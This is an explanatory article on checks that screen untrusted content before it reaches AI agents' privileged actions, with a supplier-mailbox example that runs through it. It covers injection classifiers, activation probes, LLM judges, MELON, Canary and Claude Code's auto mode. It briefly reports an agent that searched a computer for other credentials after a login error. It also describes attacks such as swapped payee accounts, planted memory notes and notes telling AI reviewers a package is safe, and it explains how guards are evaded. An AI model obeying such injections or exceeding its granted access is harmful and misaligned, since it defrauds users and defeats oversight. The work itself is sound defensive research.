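# AI gates that decide whether untrusted content may reach a privileged channel, and how they fail

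## Untrusted content, privileged channels and the gate between them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. A program runs the model in a loop. It gives the model some text, the model proposes an action such as opening a file or sending a message, and the program carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Much of that text comes from strangers. An agent that handles email reads whatever people send it, and it may also be able to send mail, run commands or move money. Many developers therefore put a check between the outside text and these powers, usually a trained classifier or a second language model, which decides whether the text may go further.

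### The supplier mailbox

Suppose a small firm asks an agent to summarise the week's supplier emails and pay the invoices that are due. The agent can search the mailbox, open attachments, send replies and order payments from the firm's bank account.

The only trusted text here is the firm's request and the standing instructions that the agent's operator wrote (the system prompt). The emails, the attached invoices and any web page behind a link are untrusted content, meaning that someone other than the user or operator could have written or altered them. Even an honest supplier's invoice is untrusted in this sense, because the label depends on who could have written the text, not on whether the text is honest. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) also classes tool results, the outputs of other agents and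 stored memory as untrusted. It counts the user's own input as trusted, but warns that this can be wrong, because an attacker can trick a user into pasting in hostile text.

A privileged channel is any input that can steer privileged actions, such as ordering a payment or emailing a firm's records to an outsider. The obvious one is the context of the model that holds the payment tool, which is all the text the model reads when it chooses its next step. Memory is a less obvious one. In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied OpenClaw, an assistant that keeps notes in files and reloads them at the start of each session. They planted in those notes a convention of adding an extra section to finished documents, which no user had asked for. The assistant added the section in 14 of 30 office tasks, compared with none when the note was absent.

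*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on working agent applications, includes a case very close to the supplier mailbox. An outsider submitted an invoice with a note attached, and a user then asked a banking assistant to help pay the bill. In one run, the assistant chose the attacker's payee over the registered vendor and filled in a payment method. It then asked the user to confirm, as its system prompt required, and the run ended there. No money moved, so the benchmark scored the attack as a failure. That score is fair, but the assistant had already made the wrong choice, and only the user could still have prevented a loss, by noticing the error. *A2AS* (2025), a proposed security framework for agents, describes a similar scenario in which the attacker's bank account number replaces the supplier's. The framework's premise is that employees cannot reliably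 check such details at scale.

### Why the model has no firm boundary of its own

Prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows instructions in text that its developers meant it only to read. The name dates from 2022 and is modelled on SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, a website inserts a visitor's input directly into a database command, so an attacker can type something that the database executes. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which set the structure of the command before the input arrives, so the database cannot parse the input as a command.

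In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models have no such cure. A database engine treats commands differently from data, but a language model receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one, whoever wrote the earlier ones.

Developers mark the parts of the sequence with tags for the user's turn and for tool output, or with warnings that what follows is only data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates these as useful practices that fall short of a hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers some evidence about why. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognise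 which role tag surrounded a passage. They used identical passages under every tag, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. In a short conversation, style still outweighed the tags. The probe gave passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being that reasoning when the tags were correct, 83% when all tags were removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as the user's words. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most. In the supplier mailbox, then, a line in an invoice that sounds like the firm's own bookkeeper may carry some of the bookkeeper's authority.

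Models have become much harder to fool. The Decoder, drawing on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, reports that attacks on the model as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the preceding model. These rates apply only to the attacks tested. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

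### What a gate can judge

"Promotion gate", or "gate" for short, is a descriptive name for a check that decides whether untrusted content, or something derived from it, may influence a privileged channel or action. The literature has no single term for this. Many authors use "guardrail", "detector" or "injection classifier", and OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses "AI firewalling". Ma and colleagues use a "Gatekeeper" to decide which remembered claims may guide later actions. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a study of AI tools that analyse suspicious programs, uses "promotion" for when material gains a new role, such as that of an instruction or of confirmed evidence. Researchers who track how information flows through programs use "endorsement" for explicitly relabelling an untrusted value as trusted.

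In the supplier mailbox, a gate could sit in three places. It could read each email before the agent does and hold back the suspicious ones. This works best on text that contains explicit instructions to a machine, and less well on a plausible lie. OpenAI says that spotting a well-developed attack becomes as hard as spotting misinformation, often without the necessary context. For example, an email announcing a supplier's new bank details may contain no instructions, so the gate would have to determine whether the announcement is true.

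Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested a version of this difficulty with 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One email in each pair claimed that somebody had already authorised the assistant to act, and the other made an ordinary request. If the user has asked only for a summary, the claim is false, but the evidence is in what the user delegated, not in the email. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard classifier, given only the emails, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two kinds apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test is somewhat unfair to the classifiers, which Meta trained to find cruder attacks, but it shows that even a better classifier could not tell from the email alone whether the user had authorised the action.

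A gate could instead judge a single value. One component extracts the account number from the invoice and discards the surrounding text, and the gate decides whether that number may go into the payment form. The gate then has no wording to judge, and a fraudulent account number looks like any other, so it needs something to compare the number with, such as the firm's own supplier records. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes two attacks. In one, injected text switches the agent from the transfer the user wanted to a different payment function. In the other, a user asks the agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner, and a false "correction" to the bill changes only the total, so the agent picks the right tool and recipient but sends the wrong amount.

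The gate could instead wait until the agent proposes an action, such as a payment of a given sum to a given account, and compare it with what the user asked for. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a design for coding agents, treats every tool call as an untrusted request because the model that wrote it had been reading untrusted text. The surrounding program checks the call against permissions stored outside the conversation. The gate's position matters here too, because according to *CAGE* (2026), a classifier's approval of a tool call does not cover what the agent later decides based on the tool's answer. For example, the gate should let the agent open an invoice, since that is harmless. But if the invoice contains a false account number, the payment that follows will look like the one the firm requested unless the gate has an independent record of the supplier's bank account.

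### Counting a gate's errors

Suppose 1,000 emails arrive, 20 of them attacks and 980 honest. The gate catches 17 of the attacks and misses 3. Its false negative rate, the share of dangerous items that it lets through, is 3/20, or 15%. It also flags 49 of the honest emails, so its false positive rate, the share of harmless items that it blocks or flags, is 49/980, or 5%. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, give the formal version. Let D(x) be 1 if the detector D flags item x and 0 if it does not, let X be a set of clean items and let C be a set of contaminated ones. Then:

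- False positive rate = (1/|X|) × the sum of D(x) over all x in X
- False negative rate = (1/|C|) × the sum of (1 − D(x)) over all x in C

Some authors instead report recall, the share of attacks flagged, which is 85% here. Neither rate depends on how common attacks are, but the share of alarms that are false does. Here, 49 of the gate's 66 alarms, about three in four, concern honest mail.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal against the whole system. If the agent ignores two of the three attacks that passed the gate and pays the wrong account on the third, the attack success rate is 1/20, or 5%, although the gate missed 15%. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports on a public contest to attack an email assistant. It separates the two measures by first counting the submissions that made the assistant send the forbidden email, then counting how many of those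 also escaped the detector.

Success rates also depend on how many attempts an attacker gets. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for detecting injections in web pages, counts a case as a successful attack if any attempt works, and reports first attempts separately. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding tasks, where the attack success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the later figures would be about 38% and 99%, so some targets were evidently much harder to attack than others. The single-attempt figure still greatly understates the risk when an attacker can keep sending emails.

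Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the gate flags an item. Invented figures for the same 1,000 emails show the effect:

| Threshold | Attacks missed (of 20) | False negative rate | Honest emails flagged (of 980) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 30% | 10 | 1% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 15% | 49 | 5% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 5% | 196 | 20% |

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more legitimate content, because the scores of the two overlap. A real supplier chasing a late payment, for example, can sound a lot like a fraudster. For this reason, Jia and colleagues object to studies that report only AUC, the area under the curve that plots attacks caught against false alarms across all thresholds. AUC measures how well a detector ranks contaminated items above clean ones. But a deployed gate uses a single threshold, and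 a high AUC does not guarantee that the gate's developers can find a good one in advance.

The two errors have different consequences. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), software masks the untrusted parts of a screen. A false negative exposes the model that controls the tools to an attacker's text, which breaks the safety guarantee, while a false positive might hide a button the agent needs. A very low threshold would reduce false negatives but produce more false alarms, which Jia and colleagues warn lead to needless inspections and eventually to people abandoning the detector. At the lowest threshold in the table, someone at the firm would review 196 honest emails to catch two more attacks than at the middle threshold.

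All these counts assume a fixed set of attacks, but an adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack in response. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adds that an evaluation should not artificially limit the attacker's computing budget. It also follows the long-standing security rule of assuming that the adversary knows how the system works, so that the test measures the strength of the defence and not the ignorance of the attacker. How much the attacker can observe still varies, from the model's full internals to only its final output. Suppose the senders of the 17 blocked emails keep rewriting them, and 12 now get through. The gate has missed 15 of the 20 attacks, and its false negative rate has risen from 15% to 75% with no change to the classifier or the threshold.

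### A rule about sources

Architectural separation takes a different approach. Code outside the models limits what untrusted content can affect, and it goes by where the data came from, whatever the data says. For the supplier mailbox the rule might be that the payee's account number always comes from a register that the firm's own staff maintain, and never from an email. A perfectly persuasive invoice then fails for the same reason as a clumsy one. David C recommends safeguards of this deterministic kind, and quotes a rule of thumb that a model reading a party's text should keep only that party's privileges. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, describe systems that give untrusted text to a separate model without tools, and they prove limits on what such text can influence. (The phrase has a second use: in *ASIDE* (2025) it refers to a change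 inside the model itself, which leaves the model to do the separating.)

When a supplier really does change banks, such a rule blocks the honest notice too, until a member of staff updates the register. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object more generally that a system that cuts every dependence on outside content will also ignore genuine approvals. The rule also doesn't protect the amount due, which has to come from the invoice, so an inflated bill from a registered supplier would go through.

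A gate's protection is therefore measured by how many attacks it misses from a particular collection at a particular threshold, while a rule enforced outside the model guarantees that no email can choose the payee, provided that the code labels sources correctly and every payment passes through it. How well does a gate's measured error rate predict whether it will catch the next email, whose sender may have studied the gate? And what does the rule still guarantee once the firm has made the exceptions it needs to get its bills paid?

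## How published gates are built

The guard model is the classifier or language model that makes a gate's decision. Published designs differ in the input they give this model. Most guard models receive the suspicious text, and some also receive the user's request. The main one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, receives the request and the agent's commands but not the text that may have prompted those commands. Designs also differ in what happens when the guard model flags something, from stopping the agent to adding a line of warning.

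### Small text classifiers

The guard models that need the least computing power are small language models that developers have fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to sort text into safe and unsafe. *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, from the security company Protect AI, describes a typical one. The model has 184 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a tiny fraction of what a large chatbot has. It reads English text and returns 0 for benign or 1 for an injection. Protect AI trained it on public datasets and on injections written with the help of research papers, security competitions and user feedback. The company advises against using it on system prompts because it falsely flags them as injections. System prompts consist of instructions to a model, which is what the classifier learned to catch.

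Meta's Prompt Guard is a classifier. The first version, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), had 86 million parameters and separate labels for jailbreaks, in which a user tries to override a model's safety training, and for instructions hidden in third-party data. Its successor has a single "malicious" label for both, so a developer can no longer tell from the label which kind of attack the classifier has found. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* presents this change as a simplification. Meta also offers a version with 22 million parameters, for English text and limited hardware, which catches slightly fewer attacks.

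These models read only a short stretch of text at a time. Prompt Guard 2 has a window of 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, so Meta recommends splitting longer texts and scanning the segments in parallel. Protect AI's sample code truncates its input at 512 tokens, so a developer who copied it unchanged would leave the end of a long email unscanned. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which compares popular detectors, lists windows of up to 2,048 tokens. One newer detector, Sheltron, also receives markers for the text's role and source. But the detectors don't receive the user's request, and its absence was the obstacle in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test with paired emails.

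PIGuard is a lightweight classifier designed to detect injections with fewer false positives, according to *SpanGuard* (2026). *InjecGuard* (2024), the paper behind PIGuard, shows that small guards flag harmless sentences because they learn to treat words common in attacks, such as "ignore", as enough for a malicious verdict. The paper calls this over-defence and introduces a dataset, NotInject, to measure it.

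Each of these classifiers only returns a label or a score, and the developer's program decides what to do with it. In *MELON*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a classifier of this type on an agent and ended the run at the first flag. They point out that under this rule even a perfect detector would prevent the agent from finishing the user's task whenever an attack was present, including attacks that the agent would have ignored. In the supplier mailbox, one hostile email would prevent the firm from getting its weekly summary.

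### Probes inside the agent's model

The probes that Ye and colleagues used to study role confusion can also serve as gates. They take as input the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token, rather than the text.

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, built a probe called TaskTracker. They considered it too hard to define what an instruction is, or whether it is malicious, so they looked for signs that a text had changed what the model was about to do. TaskTracker records the activations at the last token of the input twice, once when the model has read only the user's task and again when it has also read the outside text. A linear classifier, which does little more than take a weighted sum, then judges the difference:

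Difference = activations(task + outside text) − activations(task)

To strengthen the signal, Abdelnabi and colleagues wrapped the input in instructions for the model to list the requests it was about to carry out, though they later found that this might be unnecessary. The probe leaves the agent's model unchanged. It outputs either "clean" or "poisoned", and "poisoned" covers any task that the outside text adds, even a harmless one, because they hold that a model should never execute data.

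Kale and Vishwanath (2026) describe how developers use probes in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. The probe scores each tool output using the activations just before the agent replies. If the score is high, the output goes to a slower second check, such as another language model that reads the conversation. The probe doesn't block anything itself, so a false alarm only leads to one extra check. They report that Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products.

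Probes are attractive mainly because they need little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that they reuse numbers the model has already computed, whereas a text-based guard has to process everything again with another language model. Kale and Vishwanath cite work in which placing probes in front of larger classifiers cut computation by more than a factor of ten. However, *DriftNet* (2026) points out that every such method needs access to the internals of the agent's model while it runs. A firm that rents a closed model over the internet can't add its own probe and has to rely on the provider's. A probe also learns whatever separates its training examples, and Kale and Vishwanath found that this can include how far the conversation has progressed.

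### Language models as judges

A developer can also prompt a language model to act as the guard, with no special training. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* documents one such check in Guardrails, OpenAI's free software library. The guard receives the user's goal, as tracked through the conversation, and the item under review. It returns a short description of the action, a yes-or-no flag and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

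The judge checks each tool call before and after it runs. Beforehand, it compares the proposed call with what the user wanted. If a user asks for the weather in Tokyo and the agent also tries to wire money, the judge flags the transfer. Afterwards, it compares the returned data with the request, so it also flags a weather report that includes the user's bank balance. This second check covers more than prompt injection, since a bank balance contains no instructions.

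If the judge's confidence reaches a threshold the developer sets (0.7 in OpenAI's example), the check triggers what OpenAI calls a tripwire. The tripwire halts the agent immediately, according to Cankurt's *OpenAI Guardrails*. A developer can run the check alongside the agent to save time, or run it first to avoid using tokens on a run that the check would halt.

The judge is given the user's goal, so it can flag an ordinary-looking command that nobody asked for, which a text classifier cannot do. But it tests for relevance to that goal. Under OpenAI's criteria, it does not flag actions that are reasonable for the goal, even poor ones, or related actions that help to achieve it. In the supplier mailbox, a payment to a fraudster's account would therefore pass as relevant, and the judge's documented inputs do not include the firm's supplier records.

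Judges are also slow. OpenAI reports a median of about 1.5 seconds per check for the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, and 5.9 seconds for GPT-5 mini. At the default model's median speed, an agent that waited for two checks per tool use would wait about a minute in total during a task with 20 tool uses.

### Testing what the text does to a model

Some gates expose a model to the suspicious text and check whether the model's behaviour changes, rather than having a model judge the text.

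*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) starts from a method called known-answer detection. The gate instructs a separate model to repeat a secret key, a random string of seven characters, and to ignore the text that follows. It then appends the outside text. If the key is missing from the model's output, the outside text has probably diverted the model to another task, and the gate labels the text contaminated. Otherwise, the gate labels it clean, and the application can use it.

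A model that resists injections makes a poor detector because it repeats the key even when the text contains an injection. Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their detector to be more susceptible to injections. They also trained it against a simulated attacker that designs text to still let the detector repeat the key, so that it would catch real attackers who do the same.

Let g be the detector, f the application's own model and k the key. The loss ℓ(k, g(x)) is small when the detector still outputs the key after reading text x. The loss ℓ(y, f(x)) is small when the application's model produces y, the output that the attacker wants. In each round, the simulated attacker looks for contaminated text c that maximises

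−ℓ(k, g(c)) − α × ℓ(y, f(c))

This rewards text that misleads the application while the detector goes on repeating the key. The training program then adjusts the detector to minimise

−(average of ℓ(k, g(c)) over contaminated texts) + β × (average of ℓ(k, g(x)) over clean texts)

so that it loses the key on contaminated text and keeps it on clean text. The constants α and β set the balance between the terms. The simulated attacker knows the key, which makes it stronger in that respect than a real one.

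The method depends on the outside text containing a competing task. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it works less well when the attacker wants the application to do its normal task but get a wrong answer, because altered data may be enough to cause the error. An invoice with a false account number contains no instruction for the detector to follow, so the detector would probably still repeat the key.

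MELON, built by Zhu and colleagues, tests the agent itself. An agent's next action normally depends on the user's request, but once an injection has taken over, it depends mostly on the injected text. At each step, MELON therefore runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, such as to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. If the two runs propose similar tool calls, the user's request cannot explain them, and MELON stops the agent before the call executes. For example, if an email tricks the firm's agent into forwarding the firm's records to an outsider, the second run would try to forward them too, even though it was not given the user's request about invoices or payments.

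A hijacked agent may finish the user's task before it starts on the attacker's, so MELON keeps a list of every tool call from the neutral runs and compares each new call with all of them. It turns each call into a sentence and measures how similar the sentences are in meaning, with a threshold of 0.8. For emails, it compares only the recipients, since the wording can vary. It does not stop the agent just because a call appears in a neutral run, since many injections fail when the agent has a real task to do.

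MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls, although the two runs can happen in parallel. It compares only tool calls, so it misses attacks that work entirely through what the agent tells the user, such as persuading them to make an expensive purchase. It also stops the agent, leaving the task unfinished, when the user has asked it to follow outside instructions, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues regard these cases as security risks rather than errors.

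The paper's subtitle calls the defence provable, but the proof is for an extended version that averages the results from n different neutral prompts. If μ is the expected similarity for harmless actions and θ is the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is at most exp(−2n(θ − μ)²), and a matching bound covers missed attacks. With μ = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and 100 prompts, this gives exp(−8), or about 0.03% (the paper prints 0.018%, apparently a slip). The bound assumes that the results are independent, which is doubtful when every run uses the same model and the same outside text. Adding 100 runs at every step would also take a lot of computation.

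### Three votes

*Canary*, published in 2026 by GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, is a gate in front of an agent that analyses material from strangers. In GitHub Next's example, an update to a software package adds a script that runs on installation and a note telling any AI reviewer that the change is safe. An agent that reads both might obey the note and never mention the script.

A written policy defines what counts as harm, so the note is harmful under the prompt-injection policy and the script is harmful under the malicious-package policy. Three detectors, each a language model without tools, read the material under the chosen policy and may answer only "harmful" or "harmless". A coordinator mechanically blocks the material if at least two answer "harmful", lets it through if at least two answer "harmless", and blocks it if neither answer gets two votes. Three valid votes always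 include two that match, so the last case arises only when a detector fails to give a proper answer. GitHub Next chose to block in such cases because a blocked item can wait in quarantine or go to a human, but an item let through by mistake may reach a much more capable system.

Detectors give narrow answers because an attacker's text could influence a longer report and, through it, the next agent. A one-word verdict leaves very little room for that. GitHub Next tells developers to act on a detector's final decision, not on its reasoning.

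An attack can still make a detector vote wrongly, so the gate uses three detectors. In the recommended set-up, they come from three different companies. If each missed 10% of attacks and their errors were unrelated, at least two would miss the same attack only 2.8% of the time. The benefit shrinks if the same texts fool all of them. All three models have to read everything. In GitHub Next's trial they used 31 million tokens, compared with 19 million for a single premium model that was also slightly more accurate. However, GitHub's price multipliers for the three cheaper models added up to less than half of the premium model's.

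Canary can also run a check that takes little compute before the detectors. GitHub Next found that pattern-matching rules were too brittle and raised too many false alarms, and is experimenting with a small fine-tuned classifier instead.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In early 2026 it asked for permission before each such action by default, and developers accepted 93% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic worried that people who click "approve" so often stop paying attention. The alternatives were a sandbox, which confines the agent but needs new configuration for each capability, and a setting that skipped every check. In March 2026 the company added a middle option, auto mode, in which guard models take over most approvals. Anthropic announced it in *Auto mode for Claude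 Code* as a research preview for business teams.

Besides prompt injection, Anthropic considered that an agent might misjudge how far a command's effects will reach, pursue its own goals, or be overeager. In one internal case, an agent that hit a login error started searching the computer for other credentials instead of asking. Anthropic tuned its main classifier to overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had real examples of those, and it reasoned that dangerous actions should be blocked whatever their cause.

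The first layer is a probe on Anthropic's servers, which scans files, web pages and other tool results before the agent reads them. When the probe flags something, the system still delivers it, but adds a warning that tells the agent to treat the content as suspect and return to what the user asked for. Anthropic's post explains the purpose of the warning but not why the company preferred it to a block. One likely advantage is that a false alarm does little harm. Coding agents constantly read documentation and scripts full of legitimate instructions, so a gate that withheld every flagged file would often interrupt ordinary work. But a warning leaves the decision to the model under attack, so an injection can succeed even after the probe detects it. Canary avoids this by blocking what it flags, but that also holds up every harmless item flagged by mistake. Warning is less risky for Anthropic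 because a second layer can still block the agent's actions.

That layer does not review everything. Actions pass through three tiers:

- **Safe tools and user rules.** Claude Code allows tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, and commands that the user has approved in advance. In auto mode it suspends advance approvals broad enough to run arbitrary code, since the classifier would otherwise never see the most dangerous commands. Anthropic admits that its list of such approvals is bound to be incomplete.
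- **Edits inside the project.** Claude Code allows these without a check, which spares routine coding the delay. The developer can review the edits later through version control.
- **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests, outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer go to the transcript classifier.

An unchecked edit can still do harm when something later runs the file. The classifier is therefore instructed to judge a script by what it will do when the agent runs it, and to treat a chain of commands as a single action. It is also instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised unless the user has said otherwise. For example, "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them.

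The classifier was a general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, working in two stages. It first gave a single-token yes-or-no answer, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it chose to block, it reviewed the same material again, reasoning step by step. Only a small share of actions therefore needed step-by-step reasoning, and the second stage could reuse most of the first stage's computation because only the final instruction differed. However, the second stage could only release blocked actions, not catch ones the first stage had missed. At launch, adding the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of harmless actions but raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

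### What the classifier does not see

Claude Code removes the agent's own prose and all tool results from the transcript before sending it to the classifier, leaving only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.

Anthropic withholds the agent's prose so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user implicitly approved an action. It withholds tool results because hostile text enters through them, and it argues that the classifier rarely needs them. If text in a file leads the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address, the command alone shows that the user never requested the action. Anthropic also tried giving the classifier the full transcript, but it then did worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because the transcript was longer and the agent's framing influenced the decision. When given only tool calls,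 the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

The drawback is that the classifier cannot determine where a value came from. Anthropic's example is an agent that acts on "job abc123" when the user never mentioned that job. The agent may have found the identifier in a query result or made it up, and the classifier has no way to distinguish the two. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for resistance to injection. In the supplier mailbox, the same design would show the guard model a request to pay invoices and a payment to a certain account, but not whether the account number came from the firm's register or from a stranger's email.

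Canary protects its detectors, which read the hostile text, by limiting their answers to one word. Auto mode lets its classifier reason freely but doesn't show it the text directly. This isolation is incomplete because the agent writes its tool calls after reading the hostile text and may include some of it in a command. The agent has no such isolation, which is why Anthropic added the probe. To succeed, an injection has to get past the probe, take over the agent, and then produce an action that the classifier labels both safe and in line with the user's wishes.

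### Subagents and refusals

Claude Code can delegate tasks to subagents, which are copies of the agent. The main agent's instructions look like user messages to a subagent's classifier, so every delegated task would seem fully authorised. Auto mode therefore checks each task when the main agent hands it over, while the user's real request is still visible, and can refuse it. Each subagent's actions then go through the same tiers. When the subagent finishes, a second check reviews all of its actions, because hostile content may have taken it over partway through. A flag at this stage only adds a warning to the results, so the main agent still receives the useful work along with anything a compromised subagent wrote.

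When the classifier blocks an action, the session continues. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. A false alarm therefore usually leads to only one retry. If every block ended the session, long tasks would be impractical even if false alarms were rare. But a compromised agent can also try again, so Anthropic returns control to the human after 3 denials in a row or 20 in total. In March, an unattended run ended at that point.

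### Changes since March 2026

Auto mode's basic structure was still in place in November 2026, but many more people were using it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the switch for most individual and team plans in August, and interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode. The default classifier is now Claude Sonnet 5, and the probe still only issues warnings. According to Anthropic's documentation, its servers review actions in many sessions as part of the agent's own model requests, and Claude Code denies any action for which the server returns no verdict.

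After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the project. For an upload, this includes whether the destination is public, private or trusted, since the same upload can be routine in one case and a leak in another. For a command that could discard unsaved changes to the code, it includes whether there are any such changes.

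The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that the agent loads. This helps it enforce a project's own rules, but when a developer downloads somebody else's project, that file is untrusted content too. Anthropic guards against a similar problem by not reading the classifier's settings from files inside a project, since a project could otherwise grant itself permissions. According to the documentation, Claude Code still strips tool results from the classifier requests it sends itself. The documentation doesn't mention this stripping for the server-side reviews, which are separate.

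Users can no longer authorize every action in auto mode. The classifier must always block a "hard deny" action, such as sending secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The classifier allows a "soft deny" action if it matches a listed exception or the user specifically requests it. "Force-push this branch", which tells the agent to overwrite the shared copy of some code, is specific enough, but "clean up the repo" is not.

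A model still has to interpret these rules, which are written in ordinary prose. It also rereads the conversation at every check, so a limit the user stated early on, such as "don't push", can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which code enforces before the classifier runs. Narrow advance approvals still bypass the classifier, so an approved command can run with a harmful argument. Anthropic offers a setting that closes this gap by sending almost every shell command for review, which adds delay.

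The final check on a subagent now covers its written report as well as its actions, and the classifier also reviews messages between agents. The limits of 3 and 20 denials remain, but an unattended run no longer ends when it reaches them. The blocked action does not run, and the agent continues the rest of its work.

| Design | Object judged | What the guard model sees | Consequence of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
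| Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard, PIGuard | A piece of text | That text alone | The developer decides |
| Activation probes | Outside text or a tool result | The agent model's activations | Often a slower second check |
| OpenAI Guardrails | Tool calls and their results | The user's goal and the call or result | The agent halts |
| DataSentinel | Outside text | The text, after an instruction to repeat a secret key | The application can discard the text |
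| MELON | A proposed tool call | The agent's calls with and without the user's request | The agent stops |
| Canary | Material awaiting analysis | The material and a harm policy | The material stays out, as it does after an unclear vote |
| Auto mode: probe | A tool result | The tool result | The agent gets the content with a warning |
| Auto mode: transcript classifier | A proposed action | User messages and tool calls, now also project information | The agent must find another way, and repeated denials bring in the human |
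| Auto mode: final subagent check | A subagent's completed work | Its actions, now also its report | The main agent gets the results with a warning |

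## The argument that a guard model shares the weaknesses of what it guards

Every guard described so far is a learned model, and most of them read text that an attacker may have written. In *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) argued that such guards are the wrong answer to prompt injection. He was responding to early proposals to have a second model check the first one's inputs or outputs.

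One objection is that a filter against attacks also blocks honest discussion of them. Some early web forums deleted anything that looked like an HTML tag, to stop visitors from planting scripts, so their users could not discuss HTML. A translation service that filtered out injections would refuse to translate Willison's essay, which quotes one. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured a similar effect in three small classifiers from Protect AI and Meta. At thresholds that flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, they flagged between 13% and 46% of harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. A language model acting as judge flagged only 3%, so the problem seems to be much worse for guards that react to vocabulary.

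Willison's larger objection is that in security, "a solution that works 99% of the time is no good", because attackers will search for the remaining 1%. A developer who patches a hole with another model can't know whether the result is completely reliable, whereas a programmer who finds an SQL injection flaw can apply a fix that is known to work.

### Small gaps and repeated attempts

Suppose a gate misses 5% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it stops 20 in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one passes is

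1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A gate that misses only 1% has about a 63% chance of letting something through in 100 attempts, and 95% in 300.

Attempts are independent if the failure of one doesn't change the odds of the next. They clearly aren't independent if the attacker just resends the same email. A classifier gives identical text an identical score, so 20 copies of a blocked email have no better chance than one. Language models can answer differently each time, so repetition helps the attacker more. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a very small model that obeyed injected instructions about half the time. At those odds, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 99.9% of the time, while the estimate for resending one prompt ten times was 93.6%.

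The assumption can also make the gate look safer than it is. An attacker who learns from each block is more likely to succeed on the next attempt, as tests with adaptive attackers confirm, so 64% is too low for such an attacker.

However, failed attempts can reveal an attacker. David C expects most attackers to need some practice and recommends watching for failed tool calls as an early sign. A gate that catches 95% of attempts blocks an attacker 19 times on average before the first success, if the attempts are independent. If the operator cut the attacker off after three blocks, the chance of anything getting through would fall from 64% to 14%. This works only if the operator can tell that the attempts come from the same attacker, and a fraudster writing to the supplier mailbox can use a new address each time.

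### From shared design to shared failure

A guard model has to read a text to judge it, and it is the same kind of learned model as the agent, often another language model trained on similar data. In theory, text that misleads the agent may therefore mislead the guard too. OpenAI's *How to implement LLM guardrails* (2023) warns developers that language models used as guardrails "have the same vulnerabilities as your base LLM call", and that one injection might evade both. According to Malwarebytes' *Researchers break OpenAI guardrails* (2025), the security company HiddenLayer showed that October that an attack could mislead both a judge and the model it protected, since both were language models.

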